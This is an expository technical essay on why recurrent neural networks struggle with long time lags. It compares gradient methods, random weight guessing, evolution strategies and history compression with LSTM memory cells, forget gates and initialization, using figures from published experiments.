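| Method | Two-sequence errors | Presentations | Parity errors | Presentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Newton | 29% | 2,500 | 40% | 11,000 |
| Time-weighted pseudo-Newton | 14% | 2,700 | 44% | 81,000 |
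| Discrete error propagation | 22% | 2,100 | 5% | 54,000 |
| Multi-grid random search | 6% | 6,400 | 45% | 31,000 |
| Simulated annealing | 11% | 43,000 | 0% | 810,000 |

Random guessing gives 50% errors, so three of the five methods learned almost nothing about parity. Ordinary backpropagation did worse than pseudo-Newton overall, and all three gradient methods got worse as the sequences grew longer. Bengio and colleagues judged that annealing did well on all three tasks but needed about ten times as much training as the other methods. The 11% error in the table suggests that "well" slightly overstates its performance on the two-sequence task.

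The annealing results at different sequence lengths are the most relevant to the argument about computing power. On the parity task, annealing took 510,000 presentations when sequences had at most 3 steps, 1.2 million at 20 and 810,000 at 50. The number of presentations hardly depended on the lag, so computing time grew roughly in proportion to the lag, and faster computers can keep up with that kind of growth. On the latch task, annealing did slow down as sequences grew longer, although the best weights were the same at every length. Bengio and colleagues suspected that longer sequences make the error surface harder to search even for methods that don't use gradients.

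Bengio and Frasconi also tested a seventh approach, which replaced the recurrent network with a system that moves between a few discrete states, with probabilities that depend on the input. They trained it by working backward from the state it should have ended in. It made no errors on the two-sequence task at any length, after only about 3,000 presentations. It had a somewhat unfair advantage over the other approaches on this task, because they had built in a separate chain of states for each class. They used no such knowledge on the parity task, and the system still had a 12% error rate on sequences of 250 to 500 steps after about 3,400 presentations.

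### Guessing whole sets of weights

Schmidhuber and Hochreiter (1996), in *Guessing Can Outperform Many Long Time Lag Algorithms*, tried a cruder method than annealing or multi-grid search, both of which build on earlier attempts. They drew every weight at random between −100 and 100, tested the network on 100 training sequences, and drew all the weights again if it got any wrong. The sequences had 500 to 600 steps, about ten times as many as in most of the earlier tests. The procedure found correct weights for the two-sequence task in 718 trials on average and for parity in 2,906, and the networks also classified new sequences correctly.

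In *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called a task "trivial" if random search solves it quickly. They put the field's standard tests in that class and concluded that these tests showed little about long time lags. They also passed on a warning from Bengio that other kinds of noise or other ways of presenting the input might make random search less successful.

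Bengio then joined Schmidhuber and Hochreiter to test this in a 1999 chapter, *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*. They confirmed that guessing solved the original latch task, which had three adjustable numbers, in only 6 trials, against 1,600 reported for several of the 1994 methods. But the two-sequence task in the 1996 note had been easier than Bengio's, because only the first input identified the class. With three informative inputs, as in 1994, guessing needed about 68,000 trials. Adding random noise of up to 0.2 to the parity inputs raised the average from 2,906 trials to 41,400. Bengio and Frasconi's state-based method was faster than guessing on both harder versions.

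The chapter also covers three of Tomita's grammars, which are rules for classifying strings of two symbols. Guessing took between 182 and about 36,000 trials, depending on the grammar and the network. In 1993, Miller and Giles had needed between 23,000 and 210,000 training sequences for the same grammars. Schmidhuber and colleagues added that gradient descent also gives reasonable results on these grammars when their networks are trained on very short sequences.

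### Trials, presentations and computing time

Most of these comparisons measure guessing in trials and the other methods in presentations of a training sequence. One trial tests a set of weights on up to 100 sequences, so 718 trials could require nearly 72,000 presentations, about eleven times the 6,400 that multi-grid search used. If the program rejects each set of weights at its first mistake, most trials end after one or two sequences, and the total is closer to 1,500.

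Computing time also depends on sequence length. For parity without noise, 2,906 complete trials with sequences averaging 550 steps come to about 160 million time steps. Annealing used 810,000 presentations of about 38 steps each, or 30 million. By that count, guessing took about five times as much computation as annealing, or about one-ninth as much with early rejection. Gradient methods also make a backward pass for every presentation, which roughly doubles their computation. The stopping rules differed as well, since multi-grid search finished with 6% errors and guessing continued until it made none on the training set. The trial counts therefore show that guessing solved these tasks in thousands of attempts, over lags of 500 steps, without passing any signal back through the network, but they don't establish how much faster it was.

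### Why guessing worked

The latch shows most clearly why so few random guesses were enough. The unit needs a positive self-weight, a positive starting input for one class and a negative one for the other. Only one of the eight possible combinations of signs is right, so finding it should take about eight guesses if only the signs matter. The measured average was 6. The sizes of the weights and inputs hardly matter because almost any number drawn from such a wide range is large enough. With a self-weight of 50, it takes a steady input of about 47 to flip the stored bit, whereas the noise had a standard deviation of 0.45.

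At the same self-weight, less than 10⁻⁴⁰ of an error signal would remain after each step back. The settings that guessing finds most easily are thus the ones where gradient descent gets almost no error signal. Schmidhuber and colleagues pointed out that successful guesses usually land in "flat minima", large regions where the error is low and small changes to the weights make no difference.

A random draw succeeds quickly when such regions fill a sizeable part of the space of possible weights. If they fill a fraction $p$ of it, guessing takes $1/p$ trials on average. One way to read the results is to ask how many coin tosses in a row would be equally unlikely to come out right, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of trials:

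| Task | Weights | Average trials | Equivalent coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latch, adjustable inputs | 3 | 6 | 2.6 |
| Latch, fixed inputs | 3 | 22 | 4.5 |
| Two-sequence, one informative input | 7 | 1,247 | 10.3 |
| Two-sequence, one informative input | 52 | 718 | 9.5 |
| Parity, no noise | 7 | 2,906 | 11.5 |
| Parity, no noise | 52 | 2,797 | 11.4 |
| Parity, no noise, hidden units without self-connections | 42 | 250 | 8.0 |
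| Parity with noise | 7 | 41,400 | 15.3 |

The larger networks have ten hidden units, and their weight counts are worked out from the chapter's description of the connections. Guessing took 718 trials for a network with 52 weights, fewer than for the network with seven. If all 52 weights had needed the right sign, it would have taken 2⁵², or about 4.5 million billion, trials. With ten hidden units there are more ways to store the bit, and the settings of the remaining units hardly matter. The number of trials therefore depends on how many weights have to be right, and how precisely.

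Removing the self-connections from the hidden units made the parity task eleven times easier. If computer speed doubled every year, faster hardware would have taken about three and a half years to provide the same gain.

### How quickly the search grows

Suppose $k$ weights matter and each has to land in a fraction $q$ of its range. The average number of trials is then

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{k}.$$

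If each weight only has to be in the correct half of its range, a computer a million times faster can handle 20 more such weights. If each has to be right to within a tenth of its range, the same speed-up adds six, and at a hundredth it adds three. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for training through extra layers, with the number of weights in place of the depth. The computing time for random search grows exponentially with the number of weights that matter rather than with the time lag.

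The two-sequence results show how soon this becomes a problem. Going from one informative input to three raised the number of trials from around a thousand to 68,000, because the network then has to recognise a pattern of continuous values as well as store the answer. Schmidhuber and colleagues wrote that they would never use guessing in realistic applications, because real tasks need either many weights or precise ones, which makes guessing "completely infeasible". In one of their examples, the network has to remember one particular event among many others. Each kind of event needs its own input unit, and the input weights alone are too many to guess. In another, the network has to add two numbers that arrive far apart. Guessing could not solve this task in reasonable time with any of the networks they tried, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's LSTM could.

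A 2026 program, cybertronai's *rs-two-sequence*, repeats the easier version of the two-sequence task on a laptop. With 42 weights and a lag of 100 steps, all 30 runs found a solution, in a median of 144 trials. The slowest run took 905 trials and 0.82 seconds. Unlike the original, the program uses weights between −1 and 1 and tanh hidden units, requires the output only to fall on the correct side of 0.5, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.45. With weights between −100 and 100, the median dropped to about 17 trials. The results confirm that solutions are plentiful, but because the settings differ, the trial counts are not directly comparable with those of 1996.

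The slowest run took roughly 600 million multiplications. A 1-MIPS computer of the kind Moravec described would have finished it within a day, even at a hundred instructions per multiplication, so the hardware of 1990 was already fast enough to solve these tasks by random guessing. A modern laptop can solve them almost instantly, but guessing still can't solve tasks that are much harder. At 1,100 trials a second, a year of guessing can be expected to find a solution about as unlikely as 35 heads in a row, and a million laptops would raise that to 55.

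### Estimating the gradient without a backward pass

A less wasteful kind of search has since become practical for very large networks. It starts from the current weights $w$, adds a small random change $\sigma p$ to all of them at once, and measures the error. It then subtracts the same change instead and measures again. After doing this for $N$ random directions $p_1,\dots,p_N$, it combines them in proportion to how much each one changed the error:

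$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{E(w+\sigma p_i)-E(w-\sigma p_i)}{2\sigma}\;p_i .$$

Researchers call this method zero-order optimization because it uses values of the error but no derivatives. They also call it an evolution strategy because the altered copies resemble a population of mutants. When $\sigma$ is small, the average of $\hat g$ is the ordinary gradient. Unlike guessing, the method improves a network gradually, and even a direction that helps only a little contributes.

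Its cost grows much more slowly than that of guessing. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated how far the estimate strays from the true gradient $G$ of a matrix of $m \times n$ weights, when the error changes in a straight line over the distance tested. For fully random directions the average squared deviation is

$$\frac{mn+1}{N}\,\lVert G\rVert^2 .$$

The number of directions needed for a given accuracy therefore rises in proportion to the number of weights. A computer a million times faster could handle a million times as many weights, a far larger gain than 20 extra weights. But backpropagation computes the whole gradient with about as much computation as two forward passes. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the size found in language models of about 8 billion weights, the estimate needs nearly 17 million directions to reduce the deviation to the size of the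 gradient itself.

### Recurrent networks with a billion weights

Chaubard and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization*, used this estimate to train LSTMs of up to 1.1 billion weights. The main attraction was memory, because a search can discard each unit's output as it goes instead of storing it for a backward pass. They measured memory and time per step on a single graphics processor (GPU) with sequences of ten steps:

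| Weights | Backpropagation | Search, 96 directions | Search, 512 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 GB, 0.17 s | 1 GB, 6 s | 1 GB, 31 s |
| 10 million | 45 GB, 34 s | 4 GB, 8 s | 4 GB, 41 s |
| 1.1 billion | did not fit | 40 GB, 145 s | 40 GB, 777 s |

Backpropagation was 35 to 180 times faster per step than the search when it fit comfortably in memory. At 10 million weights, it nearly filled the GPU's memory and had to process each batch in pieces, which removed this advantage. On eight GPUs, the search took 4.4 seconds per step with 1.1 billion weights and 96 directions.

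Chaubard and Kochenderfer put the cost of 100,000 steps on one GPU at that size at $2.38, which is hard to reconcile with their measurements. At 145 seconds per step, the run would take more than five months and cost about $2,900 at their own memory price of $0.018 per gigabyte-hour.

The results were close to those of backpropagation. On predicting the next character of English text, the search with 512 directions reached a validation loss of 2.50 at 1 million weights, against 2.40 for backpropagation (lower is better). At 10 million weights it again reached 2.50, while backpropagation overfitted and ended at 2.84. On a copying task, both methods had losses between 3.35 and 3.50, about what random guessing among roughly 30 characters would give. This suggests that neither method had really learned to copy sequences longer than those in training.

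In another test, differentiable neural computers, which are recurrent networks with a separate memory that they read from and write to, had to memorise a single random sequence of 100 steps. With 512 directions, the search needed one-nineteenth as many training steps as backpropagation on a network with 300,000 weights, and about half as many on one with 270 million. But each search step takes 1,024 forward passes, while a backpropagation step takes one forward and one backward pass. Counting each pass equally, the search used about 27 times as much computation on the small network and 250 times as much on the large one.

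### A population of a million

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, went further with a method called EGGROLL. The obvious version of an evolution strategy is slow on a GPU because every altered copy of the network has its own weights, which the processor has to fetch from memory. EGGROLL creates each random change to a weight matrix by multiplying each number in one short list by each number in another. Changing a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million, and all the copies can share the original weights. This made training about a hundred times faster for networks with billions of weights.

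They used it to train a small recurrent language model from scratch, with six layers of 256 units. The network computes only with 8-bit integers and has no smooth response function, so ordinary backpropagation doesn't suit it. The search used a population of 1,048,576, compared with 1,440 in the largest earlier experiment they cite. The network reached 3.40 bits per byte on new text. A Transformer, the standard design for language models, did slightly worse, at 3.58, with the same number of layers and units and the same amount of text per step. The search took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison is not very demanding, because they trained the Transformer with plain gradient descent instead of the adaptive update rules usual for such models.

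Raising the population from 2 to a million in this experiment was pure brute force, because the network, the update rule and the amount of text per step stayed the same and only the computation increased. The larger population helped a great deal, and Sarkar and colleagues described the result as evidence for "compute-only scaling" when data are scarce.

They also used EGGROLL to fine-tune much larger recurrent models on mathematics problems. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, a model with 14 billion weights improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 edition. On an arithmetic puzzle, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, a widely used gradient-based method, given the same hardware and time. These models had already learned language, so the search only had to adjust them, which seems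 to take far fewer directions than the formula above would suggest. One model with 7 billion weights, for example, improved with 8,192 attempts running in parallel.

The hardware and the method were both necessary. No machine of the early 1990s could have run a million copies of a language model, and the GPUs of 2025 could not do so efficiently until Sarkar and colleagues changed the form of the random numbers. The resulting hundredfold gain in efficiency equals six or seven years of annual doubling. The change barely reduced accuracy. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that it adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. They then halved the number of tests per direction by comparing each copy with the average of the others instead of with its own mirror image. In the same training time, this raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights on school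 mathematics problems by 14 percentage points.

### Whether the vanishing gradient returns

Evolution strategies estimate the gradient, so they might also inherit the vanishing gradient problem. However, Sarkar and colleagues mention robustness to vanishing and exploding gradients as one of the method's attractions, because testing weights some distance away smooths the error surface.

This is an advantage for a small network. Suppose the single tanh unit with a self-weight of 2 starts at 0, and its first input is −0.5 when it should be positive. After 20 steps without noise, the output has settled at −0.96, and the gradient with respect to that input is below 10⁻¹². If the search varies the input with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one copy in six starts on the positive side and ends at +0.96. The average output then rises at a rate of about 0.9 per unit of input, however long the sequence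 is.

Such jumps are more limited in a large network. The random changes to all the weights add up, so each change has to become smaller as the network grows. Sarkar and colleagues proved that if the changes shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient. With a billion weights, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.00003. If the changes shrink more slowly than that rate, the update can grow without bound on some ordinary error surfaces. The theorem describes the limit as $d$ grows, and in practice researchers tune the size of the changes by trial, so some smoothing may remain. But the larger the network, the more the search behaves like gradient descent with added noise.

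The noise is then a problem of its own. In Kaya and Hashemi's model, its strength in any one direction is about $\lVert G\rVert/\sqrt{N}$, where $\lVert G\rVert$ is the size of the whole gradient. In a recurrent network with a vanishing gradient, recent inputs account for nearly all of that size. If the influence of an input shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ per step, its share after $\ell$ steps is about $\lambda^{\ell}$, and it stands out from the noise only when

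$$N > \lambda^{-2\ell}.$$

Livi derived the same requirement for ordinary training with bell-curve noise, but in data rather than forward passes. At a factor of 0.25 per step, reaching back ten steps takes about a trillion directions, whether in one update or spread over many.

Neither of the 2025 experiments tested this. Apart from the sequences they had networks memorise, Chaubard and Kochenderfer trained on sequences of ten steps, and they used networks designed to keep the error signal from vanishing. Sarkar and colleagues updated their language model after every 100 characters and scored it on predicting the next character, for which the most recent characters are usually the most useful.

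## History compression and LSTM, networks designed around the problem

Random search does not use the error signal. The two remedies in Hochreiter's thesis keep the signal but change the network. One shortens the input sequence, and the other uses a unit with a constant error signal. He tried both on the same workstations where his conventional networks had failed, so these experiments separate the effect of the method from the effect of the computer.

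### Leaving out what a network can predict

In 1992 Schmidhuber published a way to shorten the input, which he called "history compression". If a network can predict an input from the ones before it, that input adds no new information. One network reads the sequence and tries to predict each next symbol. The program drops the symbols that this network predicts to within a fixed tolerance and passes the rest, along with their positions in the sequence, to another network that performs the task. In principle this loses no information, because the whole sequence can be reconstructed from the predicting network and the symbols it failed to predict, together with their positions.

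The simplest test was the task with ten fixed symbols between the opening *a* or *x* and the answer. The predicting network could predict each fixed symbol from the previous one, without memory. After 100 sequences it predicted everything except the opening symbol, so the other network received only one symbol per sequence. When Hochreiter trained both together, they solved the task within 200 sequences, while his conventional recurrent network had needed between 5,000 and 50,000. With 100 symbols in the middle instead of ten, the two networks learned just as quickly.

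The program can drop a value that contains information if the network predicts it correctly by chance. Suppose the fourth value in a sequence is 0, 0.5 or 1, with equal probability. A network that minimises its squared error will predict the average, 0.5, and will be right a third of the time. Passing on the positions solves this, because the receiving network can detect where a value is missing. Hochreiter also tested an additional network that estimated how likely each prediction was to be right, and he passed on every symbol for which the estimate was too low.

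Several levels of prediction can compress a sequence further. Hochreiter applied this to the 40-symbol task on which all five of his conventional runs had failed. In its strings, the first symbol in each group of four determines the other three, and the groups form larger blocks in a similar way. One network reduced each string from 40 symbols to 13, and the next reduced it to 4. The last network only had to distinguish two combinations of three letters from four others. If each step multiplies the error signal by 0.25, 1.6% of the signal remains after the three steps across the compressed string, compared with a fraction of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ after the 39 steps across the original.

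Hochreiter listed eight successful runs in which he trained the levels one after another. The lowest level needed 100 to 165 sequences, the middle one 225 to 450, and the top one 10,000 to 28,000. The conventional networks had failed after as many as 750,000. Training all the levels at once worked less well, and only 8 of 20 runs succeeded before he stopped training at about 17,500 sequences. As the lower networks improved, they kept changing the input of the upper ones. In three runs, the weights grew until they overflowed the computer's number format. In six of the failed runs, the lower levels had already compressed the input fully, and Hochreiter thought these runs only needed more time. More computing power would probably have helped in those six runs, because the remaining task no longer had a long time lag.

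History compression needs predictable input. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that stacked networks of this kind had learned some grammars with time lags of more than 1,000 steps, but that they perform worse as the input becomes noisier and harder to compress. If the symbols between two important events are random, the network cannot predict them, so the sequence stays the same length.

### A unit that returns the whole error signal

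Hochreiter's other remedy makes no assumption about the input. Suppose a unit's error signal returns only through the unit's connection to itself. One step back then gives

$$\delta_t = f'(s_t)\,w\,\delta_{t+1},$$

where $w$ is the self-weight and $f'(s_t)$ the slope of the response function. The signal stays constant if $f'(s)\,w = 1$ for every total input $s$. Only a function with the same slope everywhere satisfies this, so the unit has to be linear. The simplest choice is a self-weight of 1 and an output equal to the total input. When nothing else comes in, such a unit also repeats its own output at every step, so it can store any number exactly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called this arrangement the constant error carousel.

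Mozer had already used units that keep part of their old value at each step. A time constant determines how much they keep, and the experimenter has to tune it to the task. A unit with a self-weight of 1 keeps all of its old value, so no tuning is needed.

In his 1998 article, Hochreiter described the same idea in terms of information. In one step, a network's uncertainty about fine differences between states changes by at most the average logarithm of $|\det J|$, where $J$ is the matrix of slopes from one state to the next. For a single unit, $|\det J|$ is the absolute value of the self-weight times the slope. The latched tanh unit with a self-weight of 2 keeps 17% of its error signal per step, so it loses about 2.6 bits of precision about its earlier value with each step. The sign of the output is preserved, but the exact value is soon lost. In the constant error carousel, $|\det J|$ is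 1, so the exact value is preserved too.

### When to write and when to read

A linear unit alone is not a usable memory, because it also has to exchange values with the rest of the network. If it should store one early symbol and ignore a hundred later ones, training raises an incoming weight to let the early symbol in and lowers the same weight to keep the later ones out. The outgoing weight is subject to a similar conflict, because it has to deliver the stored value at the right moment without disturbing other units the rest of the time. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber noted that, as a result, a memory unit that begins to help with a long time lag late in training can spoil answers the network already got right. Longer lags make both conflicts worse, since the stored value needs protection for more steps.

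Their solution, published as Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), surrounds the linear unit with gates. A gate is a logistic unit whose output, between 0 and 1, multiplies another value. Hochreiter's thesis already contained an early version of this, an extra unit whose output multiplied the input to the memory unit. In the design of 1997, the linear unit and its gates together form a memory cell:

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t\,g(a_t), \qquad y_t = o_t\,h(c_t).$$

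Here $c_t$ is the stored value, $a_t$ the total input to the cell and $y_t$ the cell's output. The input gate $i_t$ controls writing to the cell, and the output gate $o_t$ controls reading from it. $g$ and $h$ are S-shaped functions that range from −2 to 2 and from −1 to 1, respectively. Both gates receive the current input and the outputs of the other hidden units, so a network can learn to open them only in certain situations.

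The input gate greatly reduces the build-up of noise that makes an ordinary linear unit unreliable. Suppose irrelevant inputs vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. Without a gate, their sum over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 32. A gate with a total input of −6 lets through only 0.25% of each input, which reduces that standard deviation to about 0.08.

An error signal that enters the cell at time $t$ and leaves it $q$ steps earlier is multiplied by

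$$o_t\,h'(c_t)\;\times\; i_{t-q}\,g'(a_{t-q}).$$

Nothing in this expression shrinks or grows with $q$. If both gates are half open and the stored value and the cell's input are near zero, the factor is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or one eighth, whether after 10 steps or 1,000. A conventional unit that multiplies the signal by 0.25 at each step keeps less than a millionth of it after 10 steps.

To guarantee this, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cut off error signals once they leave a cell. The signals still change the cell's incoming weights but travel no further back. In a few experiments they let the signals continue, which made no significant difference because signals outside the cells vanish quickly. LSTM needs about as much computation per weight and time step as backpropagation through time. Each cell has two gates, so replacing every hidden unit with a cell can multiply the number of weights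 by up to nine, but the extra computation does not depend on the time lag.

The gradient can still vanish if most of a cell's inputs have the same sign, because the stored value then drifts far from zero, where the slope of $h$ is tiny. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber prevented this by starting the input gates almost closed. Networks also tended to use their cells early in training for jobs that need no memory, such as supplying a constant, and took a long time to free them again. To avoid this, they either started the output gates almost closed or added cells only once the error had stopped falling.

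### The same task with and without a memory cell

The clearest comparison in the 1997 paper uses the kind of sequence on which Hochreiter had tested his conventional networks. The first symbol returns at the end, after a fixed series of other symbols, and the network has to predict every next symbol. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained conventional networks with backpropagation through time and with real-time recurrent learning, the algorithm from the thesis that computes gradients forward in time. The LSTM network had the same layout, except that a memory cell with an input gate replaced the single hidden unit:

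| Method | Time lag | Weights | Successful runs | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning | 4 | 36 | 78% | 1,043,000 |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 144 | 0% | over 5 million |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 100 | 10,404 | 0% | over 5 million |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 10,404 | 0% | over 5 million |
| History compression | 100 | 10,506 | 33% | 32,400 |
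| LSTM | 100 | 10,504 | 100% | 5,040 |

The change added about 1% to the number of weights. All 18 LSTM runs succeeded, after an average of 5,040 sequences, while the conventional networks still failed after 5 million, almost a thousand times as many. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber set that limit because their computing time was limited, so the result does not prove that a conventional network would never learn the task.

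The successful runs also didn't need an unusual computer. An average run took about 5 billion weight updates, counting each weight separately at each time step. At a hundred instructions per update, a 1-MIPS machine of the kind Moravec described would have finished in about six days, as long as some of Hochreiter's runs took in 1991.

When the researchers replaced the fixed series with random symbols, history compression failed, as did both conventional methods. LSTM, which did not depend on regularities in the input, still succeeded in every run, after an average of 5,680 sequences.

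On shorter lags the advantage was smaller. The embedded Reber grammar, a standard test at the time, generates strings of letters in which the second letter returns as the second to last, at least nine steps later. These are results for predicting each next letter:

| Method | Weights | Successful runs | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning, 3 hidden units | about 170 | "some fraction" | 173,000 |
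| Real-time recurrent learning, 12 hidden units | about 494 | "some fraction" | 25,000 |
| Elman network | about 435 | 0% | over 200,000 |
| Recurrent cascade-correlation | 119–198 | 50% | 182,000 |
| LSTM, slowest setting | 264 | 100% | 39,740 |
| LSTM, fastest setting | 276 | 100% | 8,440 |

An Elman network passes errors back only one step, and recurrent cascade-correlation adds hidden units one at a time during training. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers, so the conditions were not identical. The experiments with real-time recurrent learning used an easier version of the task with more short strings. LSTM failed in 2 of 150 runs. Its fastest setting was about three times as fast as the best conventional result, whereas at a lag of 100 steps the difference was at least a thousandfold.

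### Lags of up to a thousand steps

The longest lags occurred in a task with random distractors. The network receives *x* or *y* near the start, then many irrelevant symbols, then a trigger, and must output whichever of the two it received. LSTM learned this after 30,000 sequences when the minimum lag was 51 steps, and after 49,000 when it was 1,001 steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber emphasised how slowly the number of training sequences grew, but they had also increased the number of different distractors with the lag, so the network grew from 364 weights to 6,064. At the longer lag, the 364-weight network took 203,000 sequences, with fewer different distractors that each appeared more often.

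They also designed a task that needs precise numbers, the adding problem. Each step supplies a random number between −1 and 1 and a marker. Exactly two of the numbers are marked, and at the end the network has to output their sum, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A network with 93 weights learned this at every length they tried. At 1,000 steps, runs took between 370,000 and about 2 million training sequences, and afterwards at most 3 of 2,560 new sequences had an error above the limit of 0.04. Because the memory cell is an adder, this task may suit it too well, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also tried replacing the sum with a product. The network learned this too, but at a length of 100 steps it needed about 1.3 million training sequences to become similarly reliable, compared with 74,000 for the sum.

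In another task, the network had to report the order in which *X* and *Y* appeared at two widely separated positions in a sequence of 100 to 110 symbols. It learned the four possible orders after about 31,000 sequences. With three positions and eight possible orders, it needed 571,000.

For three of the tasks, results at different lags but with the same network make it possible to estimate how the amount of computation grows:

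| Task | Weights | Minimum lag | Sequences needed | Increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random distractors | 364 | 51 → 1,001 | 30,000 → 203,000 | 107-fold |
| Adding problem | 93 | 50 → 500 | 74,000 → 853,000 | 115-fold |
| Two-sequence, three informative inputs | 102 | 100 → 1,000 | 27,380 → 446,850 | 163-fold |

The last column multiplies the increase in the number of sequences by the increase in their length. On these tasks, doubling the lag requires three to five times as much computation for training. If that pattern continued, a computer a million times faster could handle lags between about 500 and 7,000 times as long. For a conventional network that keeps a quarter of its error signal per step, the same computer would add about ten steps to the lag. Extra computing power therefore helps far more once the network has the right structure. The estimate is rough because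 it compares only two lags per task, none longer than about 1,000 steps.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber ran no conventional networks on the distractor, adding, multiplication and order tasks, because those networks had failed at a lag of 10 steps on a simpler task. Random weight guessing was faster than LSTM on the two-sequence task, though not on the adding problem. All the tasks were artificial, and the largest network had about 10,500 weights. In 1997 the researchers still listed music, speech and the prediction of real time series as future work. Their experiments show that a better structure was enough to bridge long lags on computers of the time, but not that those computers could have trained a network large enough for translation or speech recognition.

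### What constant error flow does not solve

LSTM also had difficulty with some artificial tasks, such as computing the exclusive-or of two inputs that lie far apart in a noisy sequence. Remembering only one of the inputs does not improve the answer, so gradient descent has no signal for learning half of the solution first. Another difficult task was parity over 500 steps. Guessing finds suitable weights quickly, but LSTM with small starting weights does not. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber compared this to training a feedforward network to compute the parity of 500 inputs presented all at once. That task is hard even though it has no long time lag, so preventing gradients from vanishing does not remove all of the difficulty.

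The original cell also had no way to empty itself. Hochreiter had already noted in 1991 that a linear memory unit needs clear boundaries between sequences, because its value otherwise keeps growing, and in the 1997 experiments the program reset the network after each sequence. In 2000, Felix Gers and colleagues added a forget gate $f_t$, which multiplies the stored value at every step:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t.$$

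A network with this gate can process an endless stream and clear a cell when its content is no longer useful. But the error signal inside the cell is multiplied by $f_t$ at each step, so it can vanish again. If the gate stays at 0.73, a common starting value, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the signal remains after 100 steps, compared with 37% at 0.99. The modern LSTM therefore preserves the error signal over long lags only if its forget gates are close to 1, and training has to keep or move them there.

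Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, pointed out that this makes the usual explanation of LSTM circular. The gradient for a forget gate is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial f_t} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial c_t}\,c_{t-1},$$

and the first factor on the right has already passed through all the later forget gates. If these are far below 1, an early gate gets almost no signal that it should stay open. The equation describes the later design. In the cell of 1997, nothing between the steps reduces the signal.

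They tested the problem on a version of the exclusive-or task. Each sequence has one informative symbol at the beginning and one at the end, and the label depends on which of two groups the symbols come from and whether they are equal. A network that remembers nothing can identify the group from the last symbol and guess the rest, which gives 50% accuracy. LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative, learned the task on short sequences but fell to about 50% on long ones. When 20% of the training examples had both informative symbols within the last ten positions, their accuracy on the long-lag test rose to about 90% or more. A conventional recurrent network stayed near 50% even with these examples.

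In one pair of GRU runs with 100 steps, Fan and colleagues tracked the largest gradient that reached the start of the sequence. It was about 10⁻¹² when all the examples had long lags and between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ when some had short ones. Short examples for one group of symbols also raised accuracy to between 70% and 85% on the other group, which had only long examples. The gates had apparently learned to ignore irrelevant symbols in general.

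This weakens the claim that gates solve the problem by themselves, but the experiment was a severe test. The inventors of LSTM had already singled out tasks like exclusive-or as hard for it, and each class had only 1,000 training examples. Fan and colleagues also started all the gate biases near zero, which sets the forget gates to about one half, so at the start of training the cell loses about half of its signal at every step.

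Kholodniak and Prokhorov (2026), in *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*, measured how much that starting value matters. They trained 720 LSTMs and GRUs with 64 units on the adding problem and on a recall task, in which the network must name a symbol it saw at the first step. Half of the networks had conventional starting biases, which put the forget gate of an LSTM at 0.73. The other half used chrono initialization, which draws a random time span $u$ for each unit, up to roughly the sequence length, and starts the forget gate at $u/(1+u)$, or 0.99 for a span of 100 steps.

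All 360 networks with chrono initialization learned their task within 5,000 updates, compared with 120 of the 360 conventional ones. The time span did not have to be exact, since 119 of 120 networks still learned when Kholodniak and Prokhorov set the maximum about four times too short or too long. After 100 updates on the 45-step recall task, a conventional GRU was about ten orders of magnitude less sensitive to the first input than to the last. In a conventional LSTM the difference was about three orders of magnitude, and with chrono initialization it almost disappeared.

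They also tried longer training, allowing 20,000 updates instead of 5,000 for conventional networks that had not learned reliably at the shorter lengths. The number of successful runs rose from 25 to 121 out of 160. All 35 LSTM runs on the 200-step adding problem, which had all failed before, now succeeded. Many of these runs had therefore failed only because they learned slowly, and four times as much computation was enough to fix that. But Kholodniak and Prokhorov did not extend the training at the longest lengths, where the conventional networks had the most difficulty, and many runs still failed on the 45-step recall task. Better starting biases solved all of these cases without additional computation.

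### Whether more computation closes the gap

If faster computers gradually made the choice of design irrelevant, the advantage of a better design should shrink as training runs grow. Comparing LSTM with the Transformer can test this on real text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares how much computation each needs to reach the same loss (lower is better), with trend lines starting at 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations.

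The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. For the amounts of computation typical of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, the gap is estimated at about 77 times. The advantage of the better structure grew with the amount of computation. If computer speed doubled every year, hardware would take about three years to make up the smallest of these gaps and more than six to make up the largest.

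Not every change of method gives an advantage that grows with scale. In the same experiments, the Adam update rule's advantage over plain gradient descent stayed about the same at every scale, as did a modern Transformer's advantage over an early one.

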